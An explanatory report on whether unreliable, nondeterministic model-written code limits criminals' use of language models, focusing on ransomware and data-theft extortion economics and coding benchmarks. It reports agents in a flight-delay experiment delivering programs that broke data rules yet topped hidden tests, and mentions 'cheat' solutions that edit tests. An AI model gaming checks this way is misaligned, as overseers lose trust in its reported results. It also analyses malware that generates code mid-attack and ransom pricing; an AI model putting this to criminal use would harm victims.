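# Does unreliable generated code limit how useful language models are to criminals?

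## What does it mean to say that faulty code limits criminals?

Language models are AI systems trained to continue text, including computer code, so they can write programs. Criminals use them for this, as legitimate programmers do. The programs sometimes fail, and the same request can produce a different program each time. A criminal who holds a company's files for ransom and then finds that the software cannot restore them has a harder time recovering from the mistake than a software company, which can apologise for a broken feature and repair it. The question is whether unreliable code makes language models less useful to criminals, particularly in attacks where a fault has serious consequences for them.

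Unreliable generated code limits criminals to some extent. It most affects people who cannot read the code they generate and whose income depends on that code working exactly as promised. It affects skilled programmers much less, because they test what they use, and the same is true of thieves who need only a copy of the victim's data. Faulty code limits what criminals earn, but not necessarily the damage they do, and better models can reduce this limit.

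Extortion is the natural test case, and it takes two forms. In encryption extortion, the attacker uses software known as ransomware to make a victim's files unreadable, then demands payment to restore them. In data-theft extortion, the attacker steals data and demands payment not to publish it. An attacker can do both at once. An advisory from CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a group named Gunra using this "double extortion". The software requirements of the two forms differ a good deal, because the attacker has to be able to restore encrypted files intact if the victim pays, but only has to copy the files it steals.

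### Agents and vibe coding

A plain language model returns text, so somebody has to copy the code out, run it and report what happened. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the result and try again. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, trace coding agents to two developments: developers tuned models to issue commands such as reading or writing a file, and then built software that carries out those commands. Because it reads the results, an agent can catch some of its own mistakes when they show as the program runs, but it can miss silent errors, which appear only later.

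Vibe coding means describing software to a model and checking whether the resulting program seems to run, while reading little of the code and without examining its logic. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for programming in which one would "forget that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the practice, credits the programmer Simon Willison with its most precise boundary. He holds that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding but using the model as a typing assistant, even if the model wrote all of the code.

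*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) describes a spectrum of oversight from minimal review to structured testing. Few people are at either extreme. Those who review the code least include novices and non-developers who work by intuition and trial and error, according to *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). Criminals presumably vary in the same way, and how carefully a criminal checks the code partly determines how many of a model's mistakes remain when it is used in an attack.

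### A varying answer and a wrong answer

"Unreliable" can refer to nondeterminism or to the error rate. Nondeterminism means that the same request can produce different output on different runs. The error rate is the share of attempts in which the code does not do what the user asked. These properties are separate, since one model might write a sorting program in five different ways, all correct, while another might return exactly the same broken program every time.

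In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a measure that separates the two. They ran each agent several times on each task and recorded *p*, the share of runs that succeeded. Their score for outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

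Two agents can each succeed in half of all their attempts at ten tasks and still differ in consistency. If one always completes the same five tasks and never completes the other five, its consistency is 1. If the other has an even chance of completing each task on every attempt, its consistency is 0. They have the same accuracy score, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks it is good at and stop giving it the rest.

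Variation is also hard to eliminate. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) compared five programs that ChatGPT wrote for each of a large set of problems. On some problems, one program passed every test while another passed none. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from its choice of words, did not guarantee identical code. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and server load.

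Whether a user can get rid of a fault by asking the model again depends on where the fault comes from. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of C++ programs written by AI and by humans, examines whether security faults are a reproducible property of the model or accidents of a single sample. To find out, its researchers generated three independent solutions per model for every task. If a fault is an accident of the sample, variation can help a user who is able to test the code, because they can ask again and keep a better program. If it is a property of the model, asking again is likely to produce the same fault in slightly different code.

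### Saved code and live generation

How the criminal uses the code also matters. Saved code, which someone generates once, keeps and reuses, is an ordinary program from then on, and it stays the same even if the model changes or disappears. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes a similar point in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a study of 405 malicious samples with some connection to AI: the AI component "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." A saved program can still behave differently on different victims' computers, as any program can, but the model adds no new variation.

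In live generation, a model writes code during the operation, so the code can differ each time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malicious tools in active operations that change their behaviour while they run. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) covered another Google finding, that some malware families request source code from Google's Gemini model mid-attack.

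Suppose that one generated program in ten has a fault that would ruin an attack, and that a criminal plans twenty attacks. If the criminal saves one program without testing it and uses it for every attack, there is a 90 percent chance that all twenty run on sound code and a 10 percent chance that all twenty run on faulty code. If a tool generates new code for each attack, and the faults are independent, the chance that all twenty run on sound code is only 12 percent (0.9 to the twentieth power). The average number of ruined attacks is two in both cases.

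Another advantage of saved code is that test results stay valid, so a criminal who tests it thoroughly once can have some confidence in every later use. With live generation, the model may produce different code each time, so a past success is weaker evidence that the next attempt will work. Nondeterminism is therefore a continuing problem only for live generation. The error rate matters in both cases, because a silent error in saved code repeats in every attack until somebody notices it.

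### The argument and its premises

To say that faulty code limits criminals means here that faults take away so much of the value of generated code that, for costly attacks, criminals gain little from it or do better without it. The weaker claim, that a tool would be worth more if it never failed, is obvious and applies to every user.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence of attackers using AI in real operations. It also found that leading systems have uneven abilities, handling some difficult tasks but failing at simpler ones. TechInformed made a related claim in the headline of its article on the report, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

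That version is about autonomy, though, and a model that cannot finish an attack alone may still be very useful to a criminal who steps in when it goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the more reliable it needs to be. In their view, an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, describes an extortion attack run partly by a human operator and partly by an agent loop. An attack with that kind of human involvement can tolerate a fair amount of error.

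The stronger claim, about usefulness, rests on four premises:

1. Code that models write often fails.
2. The user cannot cheaply find and fix the faults.
3. A fault costs the attacker money, or exposes the attacker.
4. The alternatives, such as ready-made tools, are more reliable.

Many tests measure how often model-written code fails, but almost all of them use legitimate programming tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Results from such tests apply reasonably well to crime where the work is generic, like moving files or handling errors, but less well to software that has to work on a stranger's network. A benchmark that scores a single attempt may also be a poor guide to how an agent performs when it can try again.

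Whether users can find the faults depends on the users as much as on the model. Hughes and colleagues read forum posts in which users insisted that a person needs some grasp of programming to know which part broke, and others in which users hesitated to deploy generated attacks before testing them at length. These posts are evidence that faulty code limits beginners but not experienced programmers. However, the forums were open to anyone, so the posts reveal little about closed groups or about criminals who keep a good method to themselves. Controlled studies, in which people attempt tasks with and without a model, test more directly whether faulty code limits users.

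*Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to model a victim and an attacker who each reason backwards from what the other will do at the end. The victim pays only if they believe that payment offers a good chance of recovering the files, so an attacker's reputation affects future income. A fault that prevents recovery could therefore reduce that income. This result assumes that victims are rational and can learn how earlier victims fared. A group that plans one attack under a throwaway name has less reputation to lose. Evidence of actual losses and arrests has to come from incident records, which also have to show that the fault came from a model and not from a careless human.

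Criminals have plenty of alternatives to generated code. Ransomware-as-a-service businesses supply ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a fee or a share of the payments. Gunra expanded into such a service in 2026, and its software derives from the leaked source code of Conti, an older ransomware operation, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Gunra Ransomware Group Hitting Multiple Sectors* (2026). Hughes and colleagues also found that pre-made scripts still dominated the forums' market for crime-specific software, and that low-skilled users got little from vibe coding by comparison. The popularity of these tools is indirect evidence that they are reliable, since people may also prefer them because they are familiar or come with customer support. Ready-made ransomware has faults too, and the premise holds only if it has fewer than generated code.

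Only 12 of Unit 42's 405 samples turned up on computers that the company protects, but this does not prove that AI-written malware doesn't work. Most of the samples were research demonstrations, security tests or conventional malware with an AI brand name on it, much of which nobody had aimed at a real victim. The company's records of its customers' computers also stop in June 2025.

### Compared with what?

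The premise about alternatives makes the whole argument a comparison. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use, but definitions vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts three uses of the word. The research organisation RAND defines it broadly, as any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Security Institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI occasionally uses the word for changes between versions of a model. The paper recommends that a study specify the population, task, setting and AI system to which its findings apply.

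For a criminal the comparison can be put in money. Let *q* be the chance that generated software does its job in an attack, after whatever checking the user manages, and let *r* be the same chance for a ready-made tool. Let *S* be the stake, meaning the difference between how the attacker ends up when the software works and when it fails. Let *D* be the amount that the criminal saves, in fees and working time, by generating the code. The ready-made tool is then the better choice when

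(*r* − *q*) × *S* > *D*

and the uplift from the model is *D* − (*r* − *q*) × *S*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ready-made tool works 95 percent of the time, generated code works 85 percent of the time, and a successful attack brings in $100,000. Using the generated code then costs the criminal an average of $10,000 in lost proceeds. If the ready-made tool costs $5,000 more than generating the code, it is worth buying. If its seller instead takes a share that comes to $15,000, the criminal does better with the generated code, even though it fails more often.

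A high error rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether a criminal is better off using a model. If the alternative fails just as often, the model adds no expected loss from failure, so any saving favours it. When the stake is small, as with a batch of spam messages, even a wide gap in reliability hardly matters. Reliability matters more in extortion, where the stakes are high, but ransomware services that take a share of each payment also cost more when payments are large.

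How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. An affiliate who already receives working ransomware from a supplier may gain almost nothing from a model that writes a worse version. A programmer who builds ransomware for sale may save many hours. A beginner with no supplier, money or contacts might otherwise be unable to attack at all, in which case even poor code is an improvement for them. The baseline also changes over time, because by late 2026 the resource a criminal would otherwise use is often last year's model.

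### Usefulness to the criminal and harm to the victim

Faulty software can make an attack less useful to the criminal but more harmful to the victim. In July 2026, *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reported on an extortion attack, run by a language model, that lost the data it had encrypted. This leaves the attacker with nothing to sell. The victim has lost the files whether or not it pays, and unless it has backups, it is worse off than the victim of a competent extortionist.

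Other faults can reduce the harm. A program that fails to start earns the criminal nothing and may leave the victim untouched, and a fault that exposes the attacker early may let defenders stop the attack before it spreads. An error rate counts all these faults equally. Rabanser and colleagues criticize ordinary accuracy scores for not distinguishing a harmless formatting mistake from deleting files, and therefore measure the severity of failures separately from their frequency.

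If victims learn that a ransomware group's software does not restore files, fewer of them should pay, and the group may abandon the software or give up ransomware altogether. That would eventually reduce harm, but only after earlier victims had lost their files, and only if later victims heard about the fault before they received a ransom demand. Faulty code protects victims of data-theft extortion even less, because once the attacker has a usable copy of the data, a fault elsewhere in the software does not make the data secret again.

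## How often does model-written code fail, and what do repeated attempts change?

How often model-written code fails depends mostly on the size of the job. In late 2026, the best models almost never fail at short, self-contained exercises on a single attempt, but they fail between about a quarter and three-fifths of the time, depending on the benchmark, when they have to change a large, unfamiliar program. Asking again can improve results a lot if the user can tell whether the code works, but it helps little otherwise. A user who can't tell will also do worse than the single-attempt figures suggest if the job has many steps or the model has to get it right every time.

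### How a benchmark scores code

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks whose answers are marked automatically. In older benchmarks, a model writes a short function from a description. In the kind researchers now mostly use, an agent receives a copy of a real software project and a request for a change, edits the files, and runs any checks it chooses. The benchmark's operators then run tests that the agent could not read. They hide these tests because an agent that can see them may write code that passes them and does little else.

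The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats these as separate measures of how an agent performs with one attempt, how it performs with retries, and how consistent it is. A model can rank well on one and badly on another. Benchmarks increasingly publish enough attempts per task to calculate all three. For example, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

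The tests themselves can be wrong. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two audits by OpenAI of benchmarks the industry had relied on. In February 2026, OpenAI reported serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4 percent of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it had audited, and in July it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Tests that are too strict lower scores by failing correct code, while tests that are too loose raise them by passing incomplete code. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorised some of the published solutions, which raises scores too. Older results from these benchmarks are therefore poor measurements, and newer models have since been released.

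ExpertCrowd-SWE was built to address those problems. It has 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for projects they know well, and its makers keep 76 of them private. Before accepting a task, they checked that the marking program gave full marks to the engineer's own solution and zero to an untouched copy of the project. For 30 tasks, they also checked that the program failed "cheat" solutions, such as ones that edit the tests.

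### Scores in late 2026

The table below compares leading models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models matter here because a criminal who runs one privately doesn't depend on a company that might refuse the request or close the account.

SvelteBench, the easiest of the five benchmarks, is one developer's set of short exercises in Svelte, a framework for building websites. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks in real projects, and Vrdoljak and colleagues quote its leaderboard alongside their own results. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a change is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. The FrontierCode figures come from Anthropic's comparison of its new models with their rivals, reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The hardest benchmark is Real-SWE, for which a company licensed private code from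 other businesses and ran each agent eight times on each of ten tasks. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) lists the scores.

| Benchmark | Leading models | Open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SvelteBench | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 100%; Qwen 3.6 27B, run locally, 93.3% | SvelteBench |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 71.4–72.3% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 71.4–72.3% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
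| ExpertCrowd-SWE (partial credit) | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 63.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 32–34% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1%; GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% | None reported | Franzen |
| Real-SWE | Claude Fable 5.1, 38.8%; GPT-6 Astra, 33.8% | GLM 5.3, 28.8% | Specific Labs |

GPT-6 Astra's scores range from 100 percent to 34 percent depending on the benchmark, so a model's error rate means little unless the task is specified. The easiest benchmarks are also of little use for ranking models. Thirty-one models have a perfect score on SvelteBench, while Claude Opus 5.5, which shares the lead on two of the harder benchmarks, scores 93.3 percent, the same as a Qwen model that the developer ran locally.

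The table makes the gap between open-weight models and the leaders look clearer than it is. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matches the leaders on DeepSWE but gets about half their score on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose final tasks that were difficult for current leading models, so their benchmark separates agents that score similarly elsewhere, but it also gives all of them lower scores than a random sample of engineering work would. On Real-SWE, the first-place model succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts and GLM 5.3 in 23. That difference of eight could come entirely from a single task that one model always solves and the other never does.

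For a user who can't read code, how often a model's program fully works matters more than its average score, which includes partial credit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and three other models in the ExpertCrowd-SWE comparison have average scores of 32 to 40 percent, but only 1.0 to 3.8 percent of their runs earned full marks. The rest produced programs that did part of the job or none of it. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model, not even the leading ones, earned full marks on all five of its runs.

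The lowest of these figures is probably not the closest to a criminal's experience. FrontierCode tests whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept the code, which a criminal has no reason to care about. The typical ExpertCrowd-SWE task is a 148-word request for which the engineer's solution changed 471 lines, inside a project that the agent had to learn first. Much of what criminals want from a model is smaller than that and starts from scratch. SvelteBench is a better guide for a short script that does something ordinary, and even a model that runs on local hardware fails less than one time in ten on that benchmark. The harder benchmarks are more relevant for a large tool whose many parts have to work together.

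### Why the same request gives different code

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it might write next, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. If candidate *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is proportional to e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature that the user or the provider sets. If two candidates have chances of 60 and 40 percent at a temperature of 1, their chances become 69 and 31 percent at 0.5, and 98 and 2 percent at 0.1. At zero, the software always picks the candidate with the highest score.

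That should make the output repeatable, but it often doesn't. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. A computer that kept only three significant digits and added 4 to 1,000 would round 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but each score in a language model is the result of an enormous number of additions, and a busy server may group them differently from an idle one. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two candidate tokens are almost tied, because they can then change which one scores higher. Since the model bases each new token on everything before it, the rest of the program may then differ too.

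*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) is the first large measurement of the effect in code and covers 829 problems from three collections. At the default temperature, the programs' test outputs never matched across requests on 76 percent of the problems in CodeContests, 51 percent in APPS and 48 percent in HumanEval. Current models' programs must agree more often on short problems, because these models are right much more often and correct programs give the same output.

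Results also vary between runs on longer tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and scores still varied at temperature zero. The runs diverged within the first few percent of their text. Agents have more opportunity to diverge than plain models because each one reads the results of its own earlier actions, so a small early difference changes what it reads next. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also attribute variation to changes in the software build or the routing of requests, which the provider of a hosted model may make at any time and users can't control.

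A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it can barely change between runs even when many individual results do. In *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran an agent on the open-weight model GLM-5.1 through 32 test cases five times. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed on some runs and failed on others. An agent that looks stable to a researcher comparing models can therefore be unreliable for a user whose job resembles one of those 16 cases.

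Reusing saved code removes nearly all of this variation. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's own experiment, agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. The resulting programs' scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. When the researchers reran finished programs that followed the task's rules, starting from scratch, the scores were within about 0.0002 of the originals.

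### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a program succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because the only way to miss is to fail every time. The chance that all *k* succeed is

*p*^*k*

Suppose a small company wants a program to turn its sales records into a monthly report, and a model gets this right 80 percent of the time. If the company asks for five versions and can recognise one that works, it has a 99.97 percent chance of getting a working program, which it can save and reuse each month. If it instead has the model write a new program every month and relies on each one, which is close to live generation, the chance that the first five reports are all correct is 33 percent.

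The 99.97 percent figure assumes that failures are independent, which they seldom are in practice. If the company needs ten kinds of report, and the model can never produce one of them but gets each of the others right 89 percent of the time, the average success rate is still 80 percent. But for a report picked at random, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds falls to 90 percent, and more attempts can't raise it above that. The chance that all five succeed rises from 33 to 50 percent, because many of the failures are concentrated in one kind of report and the model is more reliable on the other nine.

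*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how strong this clustering can be. An agent running Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times, and 19.3 percent of the attempts passed. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the agent would have passed 66 percent of the tasks at least once and almost none of them all five times. Instead, it passed 24 tasks (28 percent) at least once and 12 of those (14 percent of all tasks) every time. Roughly three-quarters of the variation in scores came from differences between tasks, and the rest came from chance differences between runs.

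A given model does some jobs every time, never does others, and does the rest some of the time. Asking again is worthwhile for that last kind, but it is hard for a user to know which kind of job they have. One success doesn't show that the model will succeed every time, since this agent failed other attempts at half of the tasks it passed at least once.

Even on very easy questions, models that usually succeed don't succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test doesn't measure coding, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which programming rarely requires. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent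 when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time would all be right 89 percent of the time, so multiplication alone would produce a drop of about this size.

The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which lowers the scores, so a programmer can't infer anything about code from the 86 percent. The size of the drop is more useful. An error rate of 3 percent looks negligible on a leaderboard but becomes a noticeable problem when someone needs several right answers in a row. The drop was much larger among weaker models, up to 80 percentage points between getting a family of related questions right at least once and getting it right consistently.

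The same multiplication applies to a task with several steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time and nobody checks anything until the end, the whole task succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the user can spot a failed step and repeat it once, the success rate rises to 99.75 percent for each step and 98 percent for the whole task.

Much of agents' advantage over plain models comes from this kind of checking. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE runs, agents typically took 33 to 166 steps per task, depending on the model. If each step had a 5 percent chance of an uncorrected mistake, a 33-step run would avoid such mistakes only 18 percent of the time, and a 166-step run almost never would. To score 67 percent on such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 must have either made far fewer mistakes than that or caught most of them as it went.

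### Silent errors and the need for a check

The benefit of retrying calculated above depends on someone, or something, recognising when the code has worked. In the sales report example, if the program crashes, the company knows at once and asks for another. But if the program runs and leaves out refunds, it prints a believable total. Retries don't help with this kind of silent error, because the company has no reason to try again.

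A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt works and *s* the chance that it fails silently, with visible failures making up the remainder. A user who keeps asking until nothing looks wrong will end up with a working program with probability

*p* / (*p* + *s*)

Suppose again that 80 percent of attempts work, and that the user retries after each visible failure. If all failures are visible, enough retries can bring the chance of getting a working program as close to 100 percent as the user likes. If 15 percent of attempts fail visibly and 5 percent fail silently, that chance can't rise above about 94 percent, and attempts after the third add almost nothing. If all failures are silent, the user stops after the first attempt, with an 80 percent chance of a working program.

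Only a better check raises that limit. The company could compare the report with a month whose total it already knows. It could also ask for several programs and compare their totals. Nondeterminism is of some use here, because two programs that print different totals can't both be right. Agreement proves less, because some faults are properties of the model rather than accidents of one sample, so all the programs may leave out the refunds. *The Illusion of Safety* set out to test this distinction for security faults.

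Extra attempts are also easier to get than a reliable way to check them. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0 at its "High" effort setting, so five attempts at a fairly demanding programming task would cost about $34, which is little compared with the sums at stake in extortion. Paying for more thought per attempt is less dependable, since the top effort setting raised the average cost to $44.70 and scored lower than the setting below it. An unskilled user lacks the knowledge to pick the right program out of five and can't buy it the way they buy attempts, although an agent that tests its own work supplies part of it.

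The benchmark scores give some indication of how well agents check their own work. An agent in ExpertCrowd-SWE could run the program and the project's existing tests as often as its limits allowed before it stopped. Some of the failures will be runs that hit a limit, but in many the agent must have finished with code that looked right by its own checks and then failed the hidden tests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a benchmark named SpecBench, in which the gap between visible and hidden test results on long programming jobs grows with the size of the task, so silent errors make up more of the total as programs get bigger.

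In their flight-delay experiment, keeping the best-scoring of many attempts would have meant keeping a program that broke the rules. They ran three agents on two models, 52 times for each pairing, for a total of 312 runs. The written rules specified which data the program could learn from. Ten runs produced programs that broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores in the experiment. These programs also scored well on the hidden test, so it did not reveal the violations. The researchers found them by tracing how each delivered program used the data and reading every suspicious case.

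After the researchers threw those programs out, choosing the best of a few attempts worked. The best of three typically beat a single attempt by 0.0081 on their scale, a modest but reliable improvement over starting code that scored 0.7148. But the agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2005 and 2006, and only a third of the improvement remained when the researchers scored the same programs on flights from 2007. A check measures how a program performs under the conditions of the check. This is rarely a problem for a sales report, because next month's records look much like last month's, but it is more of a problem for software that has to run on computers its author has never seen.

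An experienced programmer who reads the code and designs a proper test makes silent errors visible, so the generous formula applies. The ceiling still limits a person who is vibe coding and checks only whether the program runs.

### Tests on malicious code

The benchmarks so far all measure legitimate programming. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) is one of the few published tests that scored malicious code for reliability. The security company wanted to know whether malware could carry little code of its own and have a model write the rest during an attack, which is called live generation. It had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 write scripts to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) or a physical one. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

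Each model had 20 results in each of three settings. On a common type of virtual machine, GPT-4 passed 10 times and GPT-3.5-Turbo passed 12 times. On a virtual desktop in Amazon's cloud, GPT-4 passed 3 times and GPT-3.5-Turbo passed twice. On a physical computer, each passed 18 times. Netskope concluded that code of this quality was too unreliable for an attacker to depend on, and that this unreliability was a real constraint on malware of this design at the time.

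A script that always answered "physical" would pass the test on physical computers every time and fail the other two, so the 18 out of 20 on that test is less informative than the low scores in the cloud setting. Those low scores combine crashes and wrong answers, which affect the retry arithmetic very differently. The surrounding software could at least detect a crash and request another script, but a wrong answer produces no error. The Netskope researchers already knew the right answer, but nobody would on a victim's computer, so the malware would carry on with the wrong one.

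OpenAI released both models in 2023, so they were already old when Netskope published its results in November 2025. Netskope's preliminary test of GPT-5, a much newer model, produced 18 passes out of 20 in the cloud setting where GPT-4 had passed only 3 times, and the company remarked that the reliability problem seemed to be shrinking quickly. With only 20 results, a score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 and 18. GPT-5 is itself now more than a year old, so the GPT-4 figures don't show what an attacker could get from a current model and aren't evidence that AI-written malware doesn't work today.

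They also matter little for saved code. A criminal who can test it and needs only one good version may tolerate even a low pass rate.

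## What does extortion need from its software?

Encryption extortion needs software that can restore a victim's files exactly, perhaps weeks after the attack, while data-theft extortion needs much less. Ransomware that can't restore files should earn criminals less, but only if victims expect the failure before they pay. Many can't know in advance, and most victims in negotiators' recent cases haven't paid. Ransomware written without AI has also lost victims' files, so perfect recovery is the wrong standard for judging generated code.

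### What recovery is worth to a victim

Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, reduce the victim's decision to one comparison. Let *v* be what the files are worth to the victim, *β* the chance, as the victim sees it, that paying will bring them back, and *r* the ransom. A victim who has no other way to recover the files, and who cares only about the average outcome, pays when

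*r* < *v* × *β*

Suppose recovery is worth $1 million to a company. If the company believes that paying gives it a 90 percent chance of recovery, paying up to $900,000 can make sense. If it believes the chance is 30 percent, the limit is $300,000. The limit depends on what the company believes, not on how well the software works, so criminals whose software usually fails can still charge the higher price until companies learn that it fails.

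Backups also lower the limit on the ransom. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) puts the loss from an attack at close to zero for a victim with a recent backup. *Ransomware Negotiation* adds a second limit, what the victim can afford.

The attacker has to guess at a price without knowing what the files are worth to the victim. Suppose that this value is spread evenly among victims from nothing to $2 million, and that the attacker makes a single final demand. If victims think paying gives them a 90 percent chance of recovering their files, the most profitable demand is $900,000. Half of them will pay it, for an average income of $450,000 per attack. If they think the chance is 30 percent, the best demand is $300,000, which half of them will still pay, and the average income falls to $150,000. Lost trust therefore lowers the price more than it lowers the number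 of payers, provided that the attacker adjusts the demand. An attacker who keeps asking for $900,000 gets nothing, because paying would only make sense for files worth at least $3 million, and no victim's files are worth that much.

### What a failure costs the attacker

In Cartwright and Cartwright's model, the criminal chooses whether to return the files. Returning them takes effort, since somebody has to match the payment to the victim and help with files that won't restore. A fault in the software that stops files being restored damages the criminal's reputation as much as refusing to return them, and the criminal still has to do the work. A vibe coder who doesn't understand the program will also struggle to help victims use it.

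The income an attacker loses from one failure depends on how many later victims learn of it. In the extreme case, they all hear about it and refuse to pay. An attacker whose software fails one paying victim in ten would then collect ten payments on average before the income stopped, including the payment from the victim whose files were lost. If the software failed one in a hundred, the average would be a hundred payments.

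Victims might instead judge an attacker by the last 100 people who paid. One failure then lowers their estimate of the attacker's reliability from 100 percent to 99, and the attacker can keep the same victims paying by cutting the demand by 1 percent. The discount has to last for the next 100 payments, so the failure costs one ransom in total. An attacker who quits after 20 more payments loses only a fifth of a ransom.

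Cartwright and Cartwright also simulated criminals facing 1,000 victims in turn. When returning files cost little and the criminal valued later income as much as immediate income, always returning them earned the most. When returning files cost ten times as much and the criminal valued each successive opportunity 10 percent less than the one before, never returning them usually earned more, because victims took time to learn that paying would not get their files back.

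Some risk of destruction can even help an extortionist. Cartwright and colleagues adapt the economist Reinhard Selten's 1977 model of kidnapping, in which a victim who offers less than the full demand risks losing the files. The risk grows as the offer falls, so the victim has a reason to offer more. This works only if paying in full keeps the files safe, so a fault that destroys files whether or not the victim pays gives the victim no reason to raise its offer.

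### Where reputation has little force

The reputation argument assumes that victims can tell attackers apart and know their records. Many current attackers have hardly any record. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 117 ransomware brands that claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of which had not been seen claiming victims before. The ten largest groups accounted for 49 percent of victims, down from 71 percent in the first quarter. A year earlier, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* found that 47 of 85 groups with leak sites (where extortionists name victims and publish stolen data) listed fewer than ten victims each.

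Victims can judge a new group only by what they have heard about ransomware in general. The new group therefore benefits from the reliability of older groups, and its failures damage their reputation as well as its own. Cartwright and Cartwright show that if victims treat all ransomware alike, no single criminal gains by returning files. But if no criminal returned files, victims would eventually stop paying. Established groups therefore have reason to build a recognisable brand, and newcomers have reason to imitate it.

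Gangs can also easily drop their brand or borrow another's. Pogorelec says some researchers were unsure whether a rival had used the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known data-theft group, in an attack on another gang. A group whose software becomes notorious can start again under a new name, but it loses any trust it had earned under the old one.

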